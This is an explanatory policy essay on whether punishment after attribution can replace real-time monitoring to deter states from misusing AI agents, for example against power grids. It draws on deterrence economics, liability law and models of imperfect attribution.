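# Whether after-the-fact attribution can deter prohibited AI uses in place of real-time monitoring

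## What does it mean to rely on attribution instead of monitoring?

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an act, and with what confidence. Police do it with burglaries, and governments do it with hacking and chemical attacks. Real-time monitoring means observing an activity as it happens, soon enough to stop it. An international agreement that prohibits certain uses of artificial intelligence could be enforced either way. Under monitoring, an observer watches AI systems at work and interrupts a forbidden use. Under attribution, the systems run unobserved, and the victim or an international body works out afterwards who broke the rule. Other states then punish the culprit, in the hope that governments that expect punishment will follow the rule.

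### A ban on attacking power grids

Under one possible agreement, a state would promise not to use AI agents against other states' power grids. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. In this case, the task would be to break into a utility's computers, find the controls and open the circuit breakers. No such agreement exists, but the idea is plausible. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on the May 2026 US-China summit, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, described a worry in Beijing that American firms will develop powerful cyber tools, keep China from using them and leave Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure exposed. The contributor thought this gives China a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse and cyberattack escalation.

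Suppose state A breaks its promise and sends an agent to attack state B's power grid. Under monitoring, an observer can see what A's agents do while they run. The observer might be the provider, the organisation that hosts the model and can see how people use it. If A's military hosts the model itself, A is its own provider, so the observer would have to be outside inspectors or their instruments. The observer notices an agent mapping the control network of a foreign utility and cuts it off before B loses power. B may never learn of the attempt, and the observer doesn't need to find out which official in A gave the order.

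Without monitoring, the agent finishes its work and a region of B loses power. Engineers restore it by hand. Investigators copy the logs from the utility's machines and compare the intruder's methods with those in earlier cases, while B's intelligence services go through what they have intercepted from A. Perhaps months later, B's government names A and asks its allies to join in sanctions. Because this response comes after the attack, it can protect the grid only if A's leaders expect it and decide beforehand that the blackout is not worth the consequences.

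That is *deterrence by punishment*, which means discouraging an act by threatening a penalty afterwards. Monitoring works mainly through *deterrence by denial*, which means discouraging an act by making it unlikely to succeed. A has little reason to launch an agent that someone will shut down in its first hour. B can also practise denial without anyone's consent, by hardening its grid. If an observer sees the violation but cannot halt it in time, monitoring provides only good evidence for a later accusation, and the agreement again relies on punishment.

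### Identification during an attack and after it

People who call for better attribution often want it to be instant. In February 2010 Mike McConnell, a former director of the US National Security Agency, wrote that the country should be able to trace an attack to its source "in milliseconds", with evidence fit for diplomatic, military and legal use. Clark and Landau disagreed in *Untangling Attribution*, a chapter from a National Academies workshop on deterring cyberattacks. They argued that "the attribution problem" is several problems, only some of which are urgent.

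One of their examples is the distributed denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker takes over many other people's computers and uses them to overload a website. To stop the attack, defenders immediately need the network addresses of enough of these machines to bring the traffic down to a level the site can handle. Mistakes do little harm, because if defenders block an innocent machine for a few minutes, its user only loses access to one website for that long. Bringing the attacker to justice requires identifying a person, who has usually taken care to stay several steps away from the machines, but this does not have to happen in real time.

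The power-grid case involves the same two tasks. To keep the power on, B's defenders must know which connections carry the agent's commands, or the provider must know which account is running the agent. Neither has to know that A's government is behind it. B does have to know that to punish A, but can take months to find out. So McConnell was asking for both the speed needed to stop an attack and the proof needed to punish one, and an agreement that relies on attribution can do without the speed. Although the conclusion can wait, investigators often have to collect evidence quickly, because traces on the machines that an attacker passed through may soon disappear.

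The *harm timeline* runs from the start of an act until most of its damage has happened or has become irreversible. The *attribution delay* runs from the same start until a government or international body officially names the culprit. Clark and Landau cite a magazine report of a 2004 intrusion in which attackers scanned computers at four US military sites and took large numbers of sensitive files, all within six and a half hours. No investigation, however quick, could have brought those files back. Monitoring has to be faster than the harm timeline to work, but attribution can take longer because punishment comes after the harm anyway. Even so, during a long delay evidence can disappear and allies can lose interest.

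Attribution also comes in kinds, depending on who does it and for what purpose:

- *Technical attribution* links an act to a group or a tool from forensic evidence. Security companies do much of it. In the grid case, a company might recognise the intruder's methods from an earlier break-in.
- *Official attribution* is the public naming of the responsible party by a government or international body. B's government does this when it accuses A.
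- *Legal attribution* treats the act as the state's own under international law, for example because a state agency carried it out, or because the state directed the people who did. If A hired a criminal gang to run the agent, the lawyers' question is how much control A had over the gang.

One kind does not guarantee the next. A company can be sure which group broke in while B's government, for diplomatic reasons, names nobody.

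All of them aim to identify a party that can be held responsible for the act. Clark and Landau point out that a machine always acts on behalf of some person or organisation, and that deterrence has to reach whoever that is. An AI agent may choose its own steps, unlike the computers of 2010, but for this purpose it is still a machine. The party to deter is the operator, meaning the person, group or state that uses the model to carry out the act.

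### Why a state might prefer attribution

Monitoring is intrusive because the observer has to look at many permitted uses to catch one forbidden use. Attribution starts from an incident, and B's investigators begin by examining B's own machines.

The difference matters most where secrets are at stake. According to Harack's *AI Verification* (2026), states fear that rivals will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies fear that competitors will learn the insights their business depends on. Human inspectors can remember what they see, and nobody can prove that they have forgotten it. The problem is acute for power grids. A's agents may legitimately probe A's own grid for weaknesses, and to tell this apart from an attack on B, an inspector would have to examine both closely. A seems unlikely to agree to that. Harack thinks software that reveals only the result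 of a check could avoid the problem, but is not confident that today's versions would withstand a determined effort by the United States or China.

Blocking actions in real time can also stop legitimate ones. Clark and Landau give the example of an emergency room, where it may be best to verify the doctor's identity, let the doctor see the patient's file and log the request. A system that blocked doubtful requests on the spot could hurt patients. An observer with the power to halt A's agents could likewise interrupt a legitimate defence of A's own networks at a bad moment. But the hospital's method works because the hospital already knows who its doctors are and can discipline them, while B has no such knowledge of A or power over it.

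Attribution can also cover actors who refuse inspection, since B needs no permission from A to examine its own substations. It can cover operators who use open-weight models, too. The parameters of these models are public, so anyone with the hardware can run them without a provider that could monitor their use, but an attack may still leave traces at the target.

This last advantage is smaller than it looks. Skilled intruders break into one computer to reach another, often across several countries, and the owners of the computers in between are victims themselves. If one of those countries will not help, investigators may be unable to trace the attack any further. Clark and Landau mention anecdotal evidence that attackers seek out such countries. They judge jurisdiction to be the biggest practical barrier to deterrence, ahead of any weakness in the technical tools.

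Attribution also becomes intrusive if governments try to perfect it. Clark and Landau argued against a proposal to attach a personal identity to every packet of data on the internet. They thought it would do little against multi-stage attacks, because the packets would identify the wrong people, and that some governments would use it to find dissidents.

### What attribution demands in return

A threat to punish violators works only if someone detects the violation, identifies the violator, has a penalty available, and is willing to impose it. If any of these conditions is not met, the violator goes unpunished.

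A blackout is easy to detect, but A can break its promise without causing one. A promised not to use agents against grids at all, so it has already broken that promise if an agent it uses breaks into a grid's systems and then stays inactive for a year. Clark and Landau draw the same contrast between disruptive attacks, which the victim is meant to notice, and data thefts, which are stealthy and often small.

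Enforcing a rule about AI through attribution requires showing that AI was used, as well as who carried out the attack. B's engineers can see commands arriving at a substation, but they may be unable to tell whether a model or people chose them. A could therefore be caught in the intrusion and still deny using AI. An observer monitoring the model itself does not have this problem. The drafters of an agreement could avoid it by banning all attacks on grids, whatever the tool, but the result would be a cyber agreement rather than an AI agreement.

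The identification needed depends on who has to act on it. A criminal case requires a named person, and prosecutors build it mostly on physical evidence from searches and from tracing payments, using network data for leads. Diplomats and intelligence services can use evidence that would not stand up in court, and usually need to know only which state was responsible. This makes B's task easier, because B only has to identify the government of A. But B's best evidence may come from spying on A, in which case B has to choose between showing it to doubtful allies and protecting the source.

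To deter, attribution has to carry a credible risk of a penalty. The Filipino developer of the ILOVEYOU computer virus of 2000 was identified but not prosecuted, because the Philippines made such acts a crime only three months after the virus appeared. Between states, the usual penalties are sanctions, expulsions of diplomats or some retaliation in kind. Even after A discounts these for the chance of getting away with it, they have to outweigh what A expects to gain.

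Attribution also deters only if B and its allies are willing to punish A. Sanctions also hurt the states that impose them, and B's allies may need A's trade, or A's help in some other crisis. Monitoring puts the hard political decision early, when A agrees to let observers in, while attribution leaves it until after an attack. By then the allies may have good reasons not to act, and A's leaders know this when they make their plans.

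### Agreements on AI use in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no binding agreement on how either may use AI, and no joint body that could say who had broken one.

They do have a set of political understandings. In September, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026). The published wording is brief. The White House text refers to a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI (quoted in *U.S.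 And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (*Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). In the grid case, B could use such a channel to ask A whether the agent in B's substations belongs to A, which could prevent a dangerous misreading. But A would not be obliged to answer truthfully, and nobody would rule on the answer.

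The nearest thing to a rule on use came in November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent described no procedure for checking this, and neither government has explained how the understanding will work, as Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The rule would be hard to enforce by attribution, because the people hit by a missile couldn't tell whether a human had approved it, and only the attacker's own records would show this.

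Broader international rules on AI seem a long way off. Trump rejected global regulation of AI in the same week that Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, binds the states that ratify it but excludes national defence.

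On 21 November, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the effort failed because major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed it under a rule that requires consensus. A campaign group had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A group of government experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

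Even a binding agreement would not settle who makes the accusation. A forum in which any member can block a decision is poorly suited to declaring one of its members guilty. If A's AI agent caused a blackout in part of B next month, B and any allies it could persuade would have to detect the agent's role, name A as responsible and impose any punishment.

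## When does the threat of later punishment deter a violator?

Before A's leaders send an agent against another state's power grid, they can weigh what they stand to gain against the punishment they expect. Economists analyse ordinary crime in the same way. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time and resources. On this view, thieves have much the same motives as other people but differ in what they could gain or lose.

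### The violator's calculation

Offenders may escape punishment, so a threat deters less than certain punishment would. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which amounts to an expected punishment of $100. For the grid attack, let q be the chance that others identify A and punish it, F the harm the penalty does to A, and B the benefit A gets from the attack. (From here on, B is this number, and the state that A attacks is "the victim".) The threat deters A if q × F is larger than B.

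Punishment also comes late. Stigler's professional criminal works out the present value of future gains and losses, which means counting a distant loss for less than an immediate one. Suppose A's leaders multiply the penalty by a discount factor d for each period they expect to wait, and the penalty arrives after L periods. The threat then deters them if

q × F × d^L > B

Suppose B = 10 and F = 30, in whatever units A's leaders use to compare gains and losses, with q = 0.6 and d = 0.95 per quarter. A penalty one year away then counts for about 81% as much as an immediate one.

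| Chance of punishment (q) | Penalty (F) | Delay in quarters (L) | Expected punishment | Does A attack for a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30 | 0 | 18.0 | No |
| 0.6 | 30 | 4 | 14.7 | No |
| 0.6 | 30 | 12 | 9.7 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 31 | 12 | 10.1 | No |
| 0.4 | 30 | 4 | 9.8 | Yes |

With these numbers, the threat deters A if the penalty comes after one year but not if it comes after three. The longest delay that still deters A is about eleven and a half quarters. Three years is only slightly longer, and raising the penalty from 30 to 31 would deter A even then. A lower chance of punishment is a bigger problem. If q drops from 0.6 to 0.4, A attacks even though the penalty would arrive within a year.

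Several steps must succeed for A to be punished, and q is the product of their probabilities, so allies' reluctance to act lowers the expected punishment just as missing evidence does. Suppose the victim detects nine attacks in ten, correctly names A in four-fifths of those, and persuades its allies to act in five-sixths of the cases where it names A. Then q is 0.9 × 0.8 × 5/6 = 0.6. If the allies act only half the time, q falls to 0.36, and the expected punishment after a year is 8.8.

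A long delay also lowers q if evidence or the allies' interest fades, and this weakens the threat more than discounting alone would.

The condition also assumes, for simplicity, that A enjoys the gain at once, keeps it even if punished, and is indifferent to risk. Becker's own version allows for different attitudes to risk. A government that is averse to risk would hold back at a somewhat lower expected penalty, while one that seeks risk would need a higher one.

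### The victims' losses are missing

The violator's condition does not include the harm to victims, so harm influences the violator only if others make the penalty depend on it. Suppose A would gain 10 from blacking out one town for an hour, and also 10 from blacking out a whole region, hospitals included, for a week. If A faces the same q, F and L in both cases, the threat deters both attacks or neither. Becker counts harm in the total loss to society, which is the sum of the net damage from offences, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them. How much a society should be willing to spend on deterrence therefore depends on the harm.

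How hard a use of AI is to deter depends on what the violator gains, while how much it matters if deterrence fails depends on what everyone else loses. The gain and the loss can differ greatly. A threat that stops 95% of would-be violators may be good enough for a rule against stealing trade secrets, but not for a rule against something that could kill a million people.

The parties to an agreement have to make penalties rise with the seriousness of the violation, rather than threaten the maximum for everything. Stigler pointed out that if a thief loses a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000. Similarly, if allies would cut off all trade with A for merely getting into a grid's control system, A has no further reason to leave the breakers alone once it is inside.

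Raising the penalty F can reduce q, the probability that a violator is punished. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when penalties are very high. Allies who would themselves suffer from a trade embargo also have a reason to find the evidence insufficient. This weakens the case for an international agreement that saves money by investigating little and threatening ruinous sanctions, an approach that follows from Becker's theory if offenders care only about the product q × F. A harsh penalty is also more dangerous if investigators sometimes accuse the wrong state.

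### Certainty, severity and swiftness

In the formula, a 10% increase in q has the same effect as a 10% increase in F. But real offenders respond much more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. Becker explained this by supposing that offenders like risk. The criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, suggests that arrest itself harms offenders, whatever the sentence, because it brings the disapproval of family and friends and a loss of standing.

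Nagin picks out five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing:

- In Florida, penalties rise sharply when offenders turn 18 and move to the adult courts. Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden drop in offending at that birthday and found almost none.
- Hjalmarsson analysed the 1997 National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, in which young American men on average put their chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher after reaching the age of majority. There was no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.
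- In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors sought much longer sentences for gun crimes by people with a felony record. Raphael and Ludwig compared gun homicides there with those in similar cities and found no apparent deterrent effect.
- California's "three strikes" law threatens 25 years or more for a third serious offence. Helland and Tabarrok found arrest rates about 20% lower among people with two strikes than among similar people who had been tried for a second strike but convicted of something lesser.
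- Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial on people who had not paid court-ordered fines. The near-certain prospect of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay.

Nagin concludes that the first increments of punishment deter, but that lengthening an already long sentence adds little deterrence. If governments respond similarly, the parties to an AI agreement would do better to make a moderate penalty nearly certain than to add sanctions against a state that already faces many.

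Evidence on policing supports the same conclusion. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, but fraud rose less. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at some high-crime locations, and total crime calls there fell by 6% to 13% relative to the high-crime locations that didn't get extra patrols.

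But these experiments tested patrols, and Nagin distinguishes police who act as sentinels, whose presence stops a crime from starting, from police who catch offenders afterwards. He thinks most of the deterrence comes from sentinels. There is limited evidence that catching criminals deters others, beyond keeping the criminals themselves off the streets, and better investigations probably don't raise the risk of arrest by much. In the grid case, real-time monitoring corresponds to the patrol and attribution to the detective. So the finding that certainty deters supports attribution less than it seems to, although the limited evidence for detectives doesn't show that they fail to deter.

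Swiftness is the least studied of the three. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, surveyed scholars who publish on crime and found that 48% thought swiftness played a major role in deterrence, while 35% knew of no evidence on it. They then tested its effect with speed cameras in Říčany, a town near Prague. When the cameras started in 2014, late approvals and a backlog delayed many tickets by up to three months. Later, the researchers had the software at the office processing the tickets randomise the order of 11,250 of them, so that some drivers got theirs within days and others only after two to four weeks. The cameras record every passing car, so the researchers could track each driver's behaviour before and after the ticket.

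A ticket cut the likelihood of speeding by 34% to 44%, and the effect lasted. Whether the ticket came quickly or late made no detectable difference. An earlier analysis by Dušek and Traxler had found effects more than twice as large for tickets received within a month, but the tickets from the backlog, some of which went out more than 4, 8 or 12 weeks late, did not confirm this. However, when a ticket went out four or more weeks after the offence, the share of drivers who paid on time fell by 7% to 9%. The researchers' explanation is that drivers infer from a late ticket that the office is slow, and so perhaps unlikely to chase unpaid fines.

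This result is consistent with the discount factor. The longest delays were about three months, which at d = 0.95 per quarter would reduce the expected punishment by only 5%, and an effect that small would be hard to detect. The study also measured how drivers behaved after being punished, while an AI agreement has to deter a government that may never have been punished. The payment result may be more relevant to states. A government that sees others take three years to accuse a violator could conclude that they are not serious about accusing anyone, and lower its estimate of q.

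A larger claim for swift punishment came from Hawaii, where a programme called HOPE punished probation violations immediately with short jail stays. Early results were encouraging, but the programme changed the certainty and severity of punishment as well as its speed. *Outcome findings from the HOPE demonstration field experiment* (Lattimore, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial that randomly assigned more than 1,500 probationers in four other places to a version of HOPE or to ordinary probation. Arrests for new crimes were largely similar in the two groups.

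### From individuals to states

Almost all of this evidence concerns individuals, mostly people committing ordinary crimes. Tyler (2024) reviewed it in *Perceptual Deterrence*, written for a US project on strategic deterrence, and concluded that deterrence works but that its effects are modest and smaller than policymakers expect. In one study of drug laws, differences in perceived risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. The risk of punishment may have little or no effect below some threshold, which one review put at around 30%.

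States may be easier to deter than individuals. According to Tyler, threats work better against economically motivated crimes such as burglary than against crimes committed in the heat of the moment. An attack on a power grid takes months of preparation by officials who can estimate the consequences, so Becker's condition may fit a defence ministry better than it fits a drunk driver.

Other differences make states harder to deter. The states that would punish a state lack the power a court has over a thief, and unlike a judge, they are harmed by the sanctions they impose. The people who order an attack may also not suffer for it. If sanctions make A's citizens poorer while the security service that ran the agent gets a bigger budget, F is large for the country but small for those who decided. The disapproval that makes arrest so damaging for an individual may also be weak for a state, and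 an accusation from a rival can even help a government at home.

Offenders are deterred by the risk they perceive, which may be quite different from the real one. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown on drunk driving that reduced offences until the public realised that the chance of being caught was still low. States with good intelligence services would probably discover such a gap sooner. Between states, underestimating the risk may be the more common problem. If the victim keeps its ability to trace attacks secret, A's leaders will underestimate q and may attack even though they would be caught.

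The numbers from this research therefore shouldn't be applied to states. Nobody knows whether governments have a 30% threshold. The finding that the chance of punishment matters more than its size seems more likely to hold for states, partly because any government can easily disregard a penalty that allies may never impose. Terrorists are a separate problem, since Tyler finds that they are not usually driven by calculations of what they stand to gain or lose.

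### Liability after harm and regulation before it

Lawyers and economists have long compared punishment afterwards with rules beforehand, mainly for accidents. Liability makes a factory pay for the damage if it poisons a river, while regulation requires it to install a filter before it may operate. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide which is better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run.

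*Knowledge* favours liability when the people running an activity understand its dangers better than officials do, because liability lets those people choose the precautions. AI providers often know more than regulators about what their models can do, which is a reason to hold careless providers liable. This reasoning does not apply to deliberate violations. A's security service knows better than anyone how much damage its agent could cause, but it does not intend to use that knowledge to take precautions.

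*Ability to pay* is a reason to prefer regulation where the harm could exceed the injurer's assets. This could easily happen with AI, since a small group with a capable model might cause losses far larger than its assets.

The *chance of escaping suit* also favours regulation. Shavell had in mind health and environmental damage, which may be hard to trace to its source or spread thinly over many victims. An AI-run data theft can also escape suit if nobody notices it. The problem is worse between states, because a victim that knows who attacked it may still have no court that can compel the attacker to appear.

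*Administrative costs* are usually lower under liability, because investigations and trials are needed only after something has gone wrong, while regulators have to deal with everyone. Monitoring all AI use to find a handful of attacks on power grids would be an extreme case. But if there are very many violations, investigating them one at a time may cost more than preventing them.

Liability seems suited to ordinary misuse of AI that does limited damage, by people courts can reach. The most serious uses resemble the health and environmental hazards that Shavell thought the law should restrict directly.

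Shavell (1983) modelled the first three of these considerations mathematically in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. In the model, a party can spend an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best x for society minimises x + p(x)h. But a party with assets y and a chance q of being sued minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), because it can't pay more than it owns. If the harm is 100, the party owns 40 and victims sue half the time, it takes as much care as it would if the harm were 20 and it were certain to pay for all of it.

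Unlike the threat of a fixed penalty, liability thus makes the injurer take the victims' losses into account, but only in proportion to q and only up to y. Regulation fails for a different reason. The regulator can't see how much harm each party might do, so it sets one standard suited to the average. Less dangerous parties then take too much care, and more dangerous ones take too little.

Using regulation and liability together is generally better than using either alone. Regulation holds everyone to a minimum standard, and the threat of liability leads the more dangerous parties to do more than the minimum. Because liability also reduces risk, the standard can be lower than it would be under regulation alone. Shavell found two exceptions to the advantage of using both. If lawsuits are very unlikely or injurers have very few assets, regulation alone does just as well. If victims always sue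 and injurers can always pay, liability alone is best.

For an AI agreement, this suggests asking providers to run a limited check, for example on agents working inside foreign control systems, and relying on attribution and punishment for whatever the check misses. The check could be less intrusive than one that had to catch everything. But in Shavell's model every party obeys the standard, because a party that doesn't cannot operate. A domestic regulator can often enforce that condition by withholding a licence. In an agreement between states, someone has to verify that A's military is running the check, which brings back the intrusion that attribution was supposed to avoid.

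Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. They asked whether liability and regulation are substitutes, as economists had usually assumed, or complements. US law often uses both. A drug maker, for example, has to test a new medicine before selling it, and patients can still sue if it injures them. In Shavell's model, there is no reason to combine the two if every injurer is sued and can pay. Kolstad and colleagues found a reason to combine them even then, because firms may not know how much care a court will demand.

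Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for an accident only if it took less care than the court requires. When a firm is unsure what the court will require, it has an incentive to take more care, both to reduce the expected damage and to improve its odds of being found not negligent. But it may also escape liability after taking too little care, so it gives less weight to the damage it might cause. It may therefore take either too much care or too little. A safety standard set in advance can correct this, and when combined with liability, it should be lower than if regulators used it alone. Genetic engineering has been cited as a field with very uncertain standards. AI is in a similar position today, since few courts have decided what precautions a provider owes to the victims of its users.

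### The dispute over AI misuse

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) notes that fraud and similar uses of AI are already illegal, and says that enforcing those laws afterwards should remain the main way to police them. Rules that apply to AI use in advance tend to burden companies throughout the economy with paperwork, and often leave responsible use undefined. Courts can instead adapt the law to harms as they appear.

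But Ball doesn't think this is enough. If AI agents could commit 10,000 successful frauds a day, the police would have to pursue each one, while the developer of the model might face no consequences and have little reason to prevent the next 10,000. He calls it unjust to put the whole burden on the police and the taxpayer.

Ball also rejects letting victims sue developers for what customers do. He argues that nobody can sue a telephone company because a swindler used its lines, and that because people use intelligence in everything they do, it is hard to say which misuses a developer could not have foreseen. He instead proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies authorised by the government would certify that a developer meets a high standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over misuse by customers. Although Ball argues for punishing misuse afterwards,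 the safeguards he wants the scheme to encourage include monitoring for illicit requests. His argument also concerns a country with police and courts, not rival governments.

Work on responsible AI has concentrated on prevention, but Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the law also needs ways to assign responsibility and compensate victims after harm occurs, because nobody can predict every harm in advance. Tran concedes that national liability law is poorly suited to harms that cross borders, and that rivalry between states makes a global system hard to build.

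Others would rely mainly on rules set in advance. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) discusses a proposal to require certain AI systems, particularly those that governments use, to be certified as law-following before deployment. Its proponents expect lawsuits and fines to be inadequate where the stakes are high, violations are hard to detect and legal immunities protect the violator. All three conditions would hold in A's attack on the grid. The proponents still think that combining advance requirements with later liability would probably work best.

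*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a developer racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (an AI able to do most intellectual work), which might destroy humanity if it is unsafe. Making the developer liable for the catastrophe is pointless, because nobody would be left to pay. The paper proposes penalising an earlier act, such as deploying the system without an independent safety certificate, and requiring the developer to deposit a large sum with an outside custodian beforehand.

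This is still deterrence by punishment, but the penalty is certain to be available because the custodian already holds the money, and it can follow soon after the deployment instead of waiting for an investigation into a disaster. States could try something similar by depositing assets that they would lose if they ran an uncertified agent. They would need a way to detect the agent before it did damage, and A would have to trust a foreign custodian with its money.

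## What if the culprit cannot be identified with certainty?

Suppose the victim of a blackout suspects two states. It could let the guilty one go or punish the innocent one. Fear of punishing the innocent state makes it hesitate, and both suspects know this. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this situation mathematically, with cyberattacks in mind. Uncertainty lowers the expected punishment, and in the model it also makes each suspect's behaviour depend on what the other suspects do.

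### A victim with several suspects

In the model, at most one of several potential attackers gets a chance to attack, and decides whether to take it. The victim then sees a noisy signal. This signal represents everything investigators can learn about who, if anyone, attacked, such as which systems the intruder targeted, where the servers were, and the style of the code. Sometimes the signal shows nothing unusual. The victim then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

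Attackers differ in how much they would gain from an attack, and only they know the amount. An attacker loses 1 if the victim retaliates against it. The victim gains y from retaliating against the guilty party, which makes up for only part of the damage from the attack, and y − 1 from retaliating against an innocent one. If the victim thinks A is guilty with probability β, its average gain from retaliating against A is y − (1 − β), so it retaliates when β is above 1 − y. With y = 0.25, the victim has to be more than 75% sure that A is guilty.

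The victim calculates β with Bayes' rule, using how well the evidence fits A and how often A attacks compared with the other suspects. A compares its gain from an attack with how much the attack would raise its risk of retaliation. The risk of mistaken retaliation that A would face anyway doesn't count, because A can't avoid it by holding back.

Baliga and colleagues distinguish three errors, and give real cases of each:

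- In a *false alarm*, the victim perceives an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. The intruders were hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to simulate one.
- In a *detection failure*, the victim misses a real attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site for over a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. European security researchers eventually found it.
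- In a *misidentification*, the victim blames the wrong party. In 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, someone broke into its military computers by way of Abu Dhabi. Investigators blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

### Two suspects, with numbers

A simplified version of the model shows how one state's attacks can make another's harder to attribute. Suppose states A and C get chances to attack equally often, the victim notices every attack, and there are no false alarms. The evidence points to the right state 80% of the time and to the other state 20%. The victim retaliates if it is more than 75% sure which state attacked, and the penalty is 30. For each state, an attack is worth 28 on half of its chances and 10 on the other half.

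If retaliation always follows the evidence, the expected penalty for an attack is 0.8 × 30 = 24. A and C therefore attack only when the gain is 28, which is half the time. When the evidence points to A, the victim is 80% sure that A attacked, and it retaliates.

Now suppose C's gain rises to 28 on every chance, so that C always attacks. Evidence against A becomes less convincing, because more of it now comes from C's attacks. For every 40 times that A's own attacks produce such evidence, C's attacks produce it 20 times, so the victim is only 67% sure and stops retaliating against A. A then starts attacking for the smaller gain too, which makes it more suspect again. A and the victim settle where the victim is 75% sure and does equally well whether or not it retaliates. The victim retaliates just often enough that A does equally well whether or not it makes an attack worth 10.

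| | C attacks half the time | C always attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's certainty when the evidence points to A | 80% | 75% |
| Retaliation against A on that evidence | Always | 42% of cases |
| Expected penalty if A attacks | 24 | 10 |
| Share of its chances on which A attacks | 50% | 75% |

A's gains have not changed, and neither have the victim's forensic skills. Yet a third of the total increase in attacks comes from A.

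This escalation is limited because suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks relative to the others. If they all attacked twice as often, none would be less suspect than before. Naturally aggressive states attract more suspicion and hold back somewhat, while milder states can attack with less risk of being blamed. Baliga and colleagues therefore criticise the 2018 US strategy of concentrating on Russia and China. Ignoring the other suspects emboldens them, and their attacks then make Russia and China less suspect. An agreement on AI would have the same problem if one state stayed outside it and attacked freely, because members with clean records could attack too and let suspicion fall on that state.

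Some attackers frame others. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In a model by Baliga and colleagues, when one attacker can imitate the others, it mostly imitates aggressive states whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence against them is the most convincing.

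### When better forensics weaken deterrence

Several changes always strengthen deterrence in the model. One is to detect more attacks, provided that investigators can identify who made the newly detected ones, or that their skill at identification doesn't depend on detection. Another is to reduce false alarms, which makes the remaining alarms more believable. A more surprising one is for the victim not to notice attacks that it can't attribute confidently enough to retaliate. Detecting such an attack deters nobody and weakens the evidence against other suspects.

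Detecting more attacks can backfire if the new detections are hard to attribute. In a hypothetical example from the paper, Iran suspects Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates against either one if it is more than 75% sure that country attacked. Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks, and the rest look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go unnoticed, look Israeli or look Saudi. Israel attacks 80% of the time when it has the chance, and Saudi Arabia 50%. When an attack looks Israeli, Iran is therefore 76% sure that Israel did it, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate.

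Iran now learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but those attacks look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, an attack that looks Saudi is only 38% likely to be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating for such attacks. Saudi Arabia, no longer deterred, attacks whenever it can. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so an attack that looks Israeli is now only 62% likely to be Israeli. Iran then stops retaliating against Israel too, and both countries end up attacking whenever they can.

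Refining evidence that was already good enough to act on can also weaken deterrence. In another example, the United States retaliates against some attacks from North Korean servers, though they might be false alarms. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses and that appears in a quarter of North Korea's attacks. When the snippet is missing, North Korea now seems less likely to be responsible, so the US retaliates less. The chance that North Korea attacks rises from one in four to one in three. Something similar could happen if an AI agreement required members' agents to carry an identifying signature, since an attack without one would look less like the work of a member.

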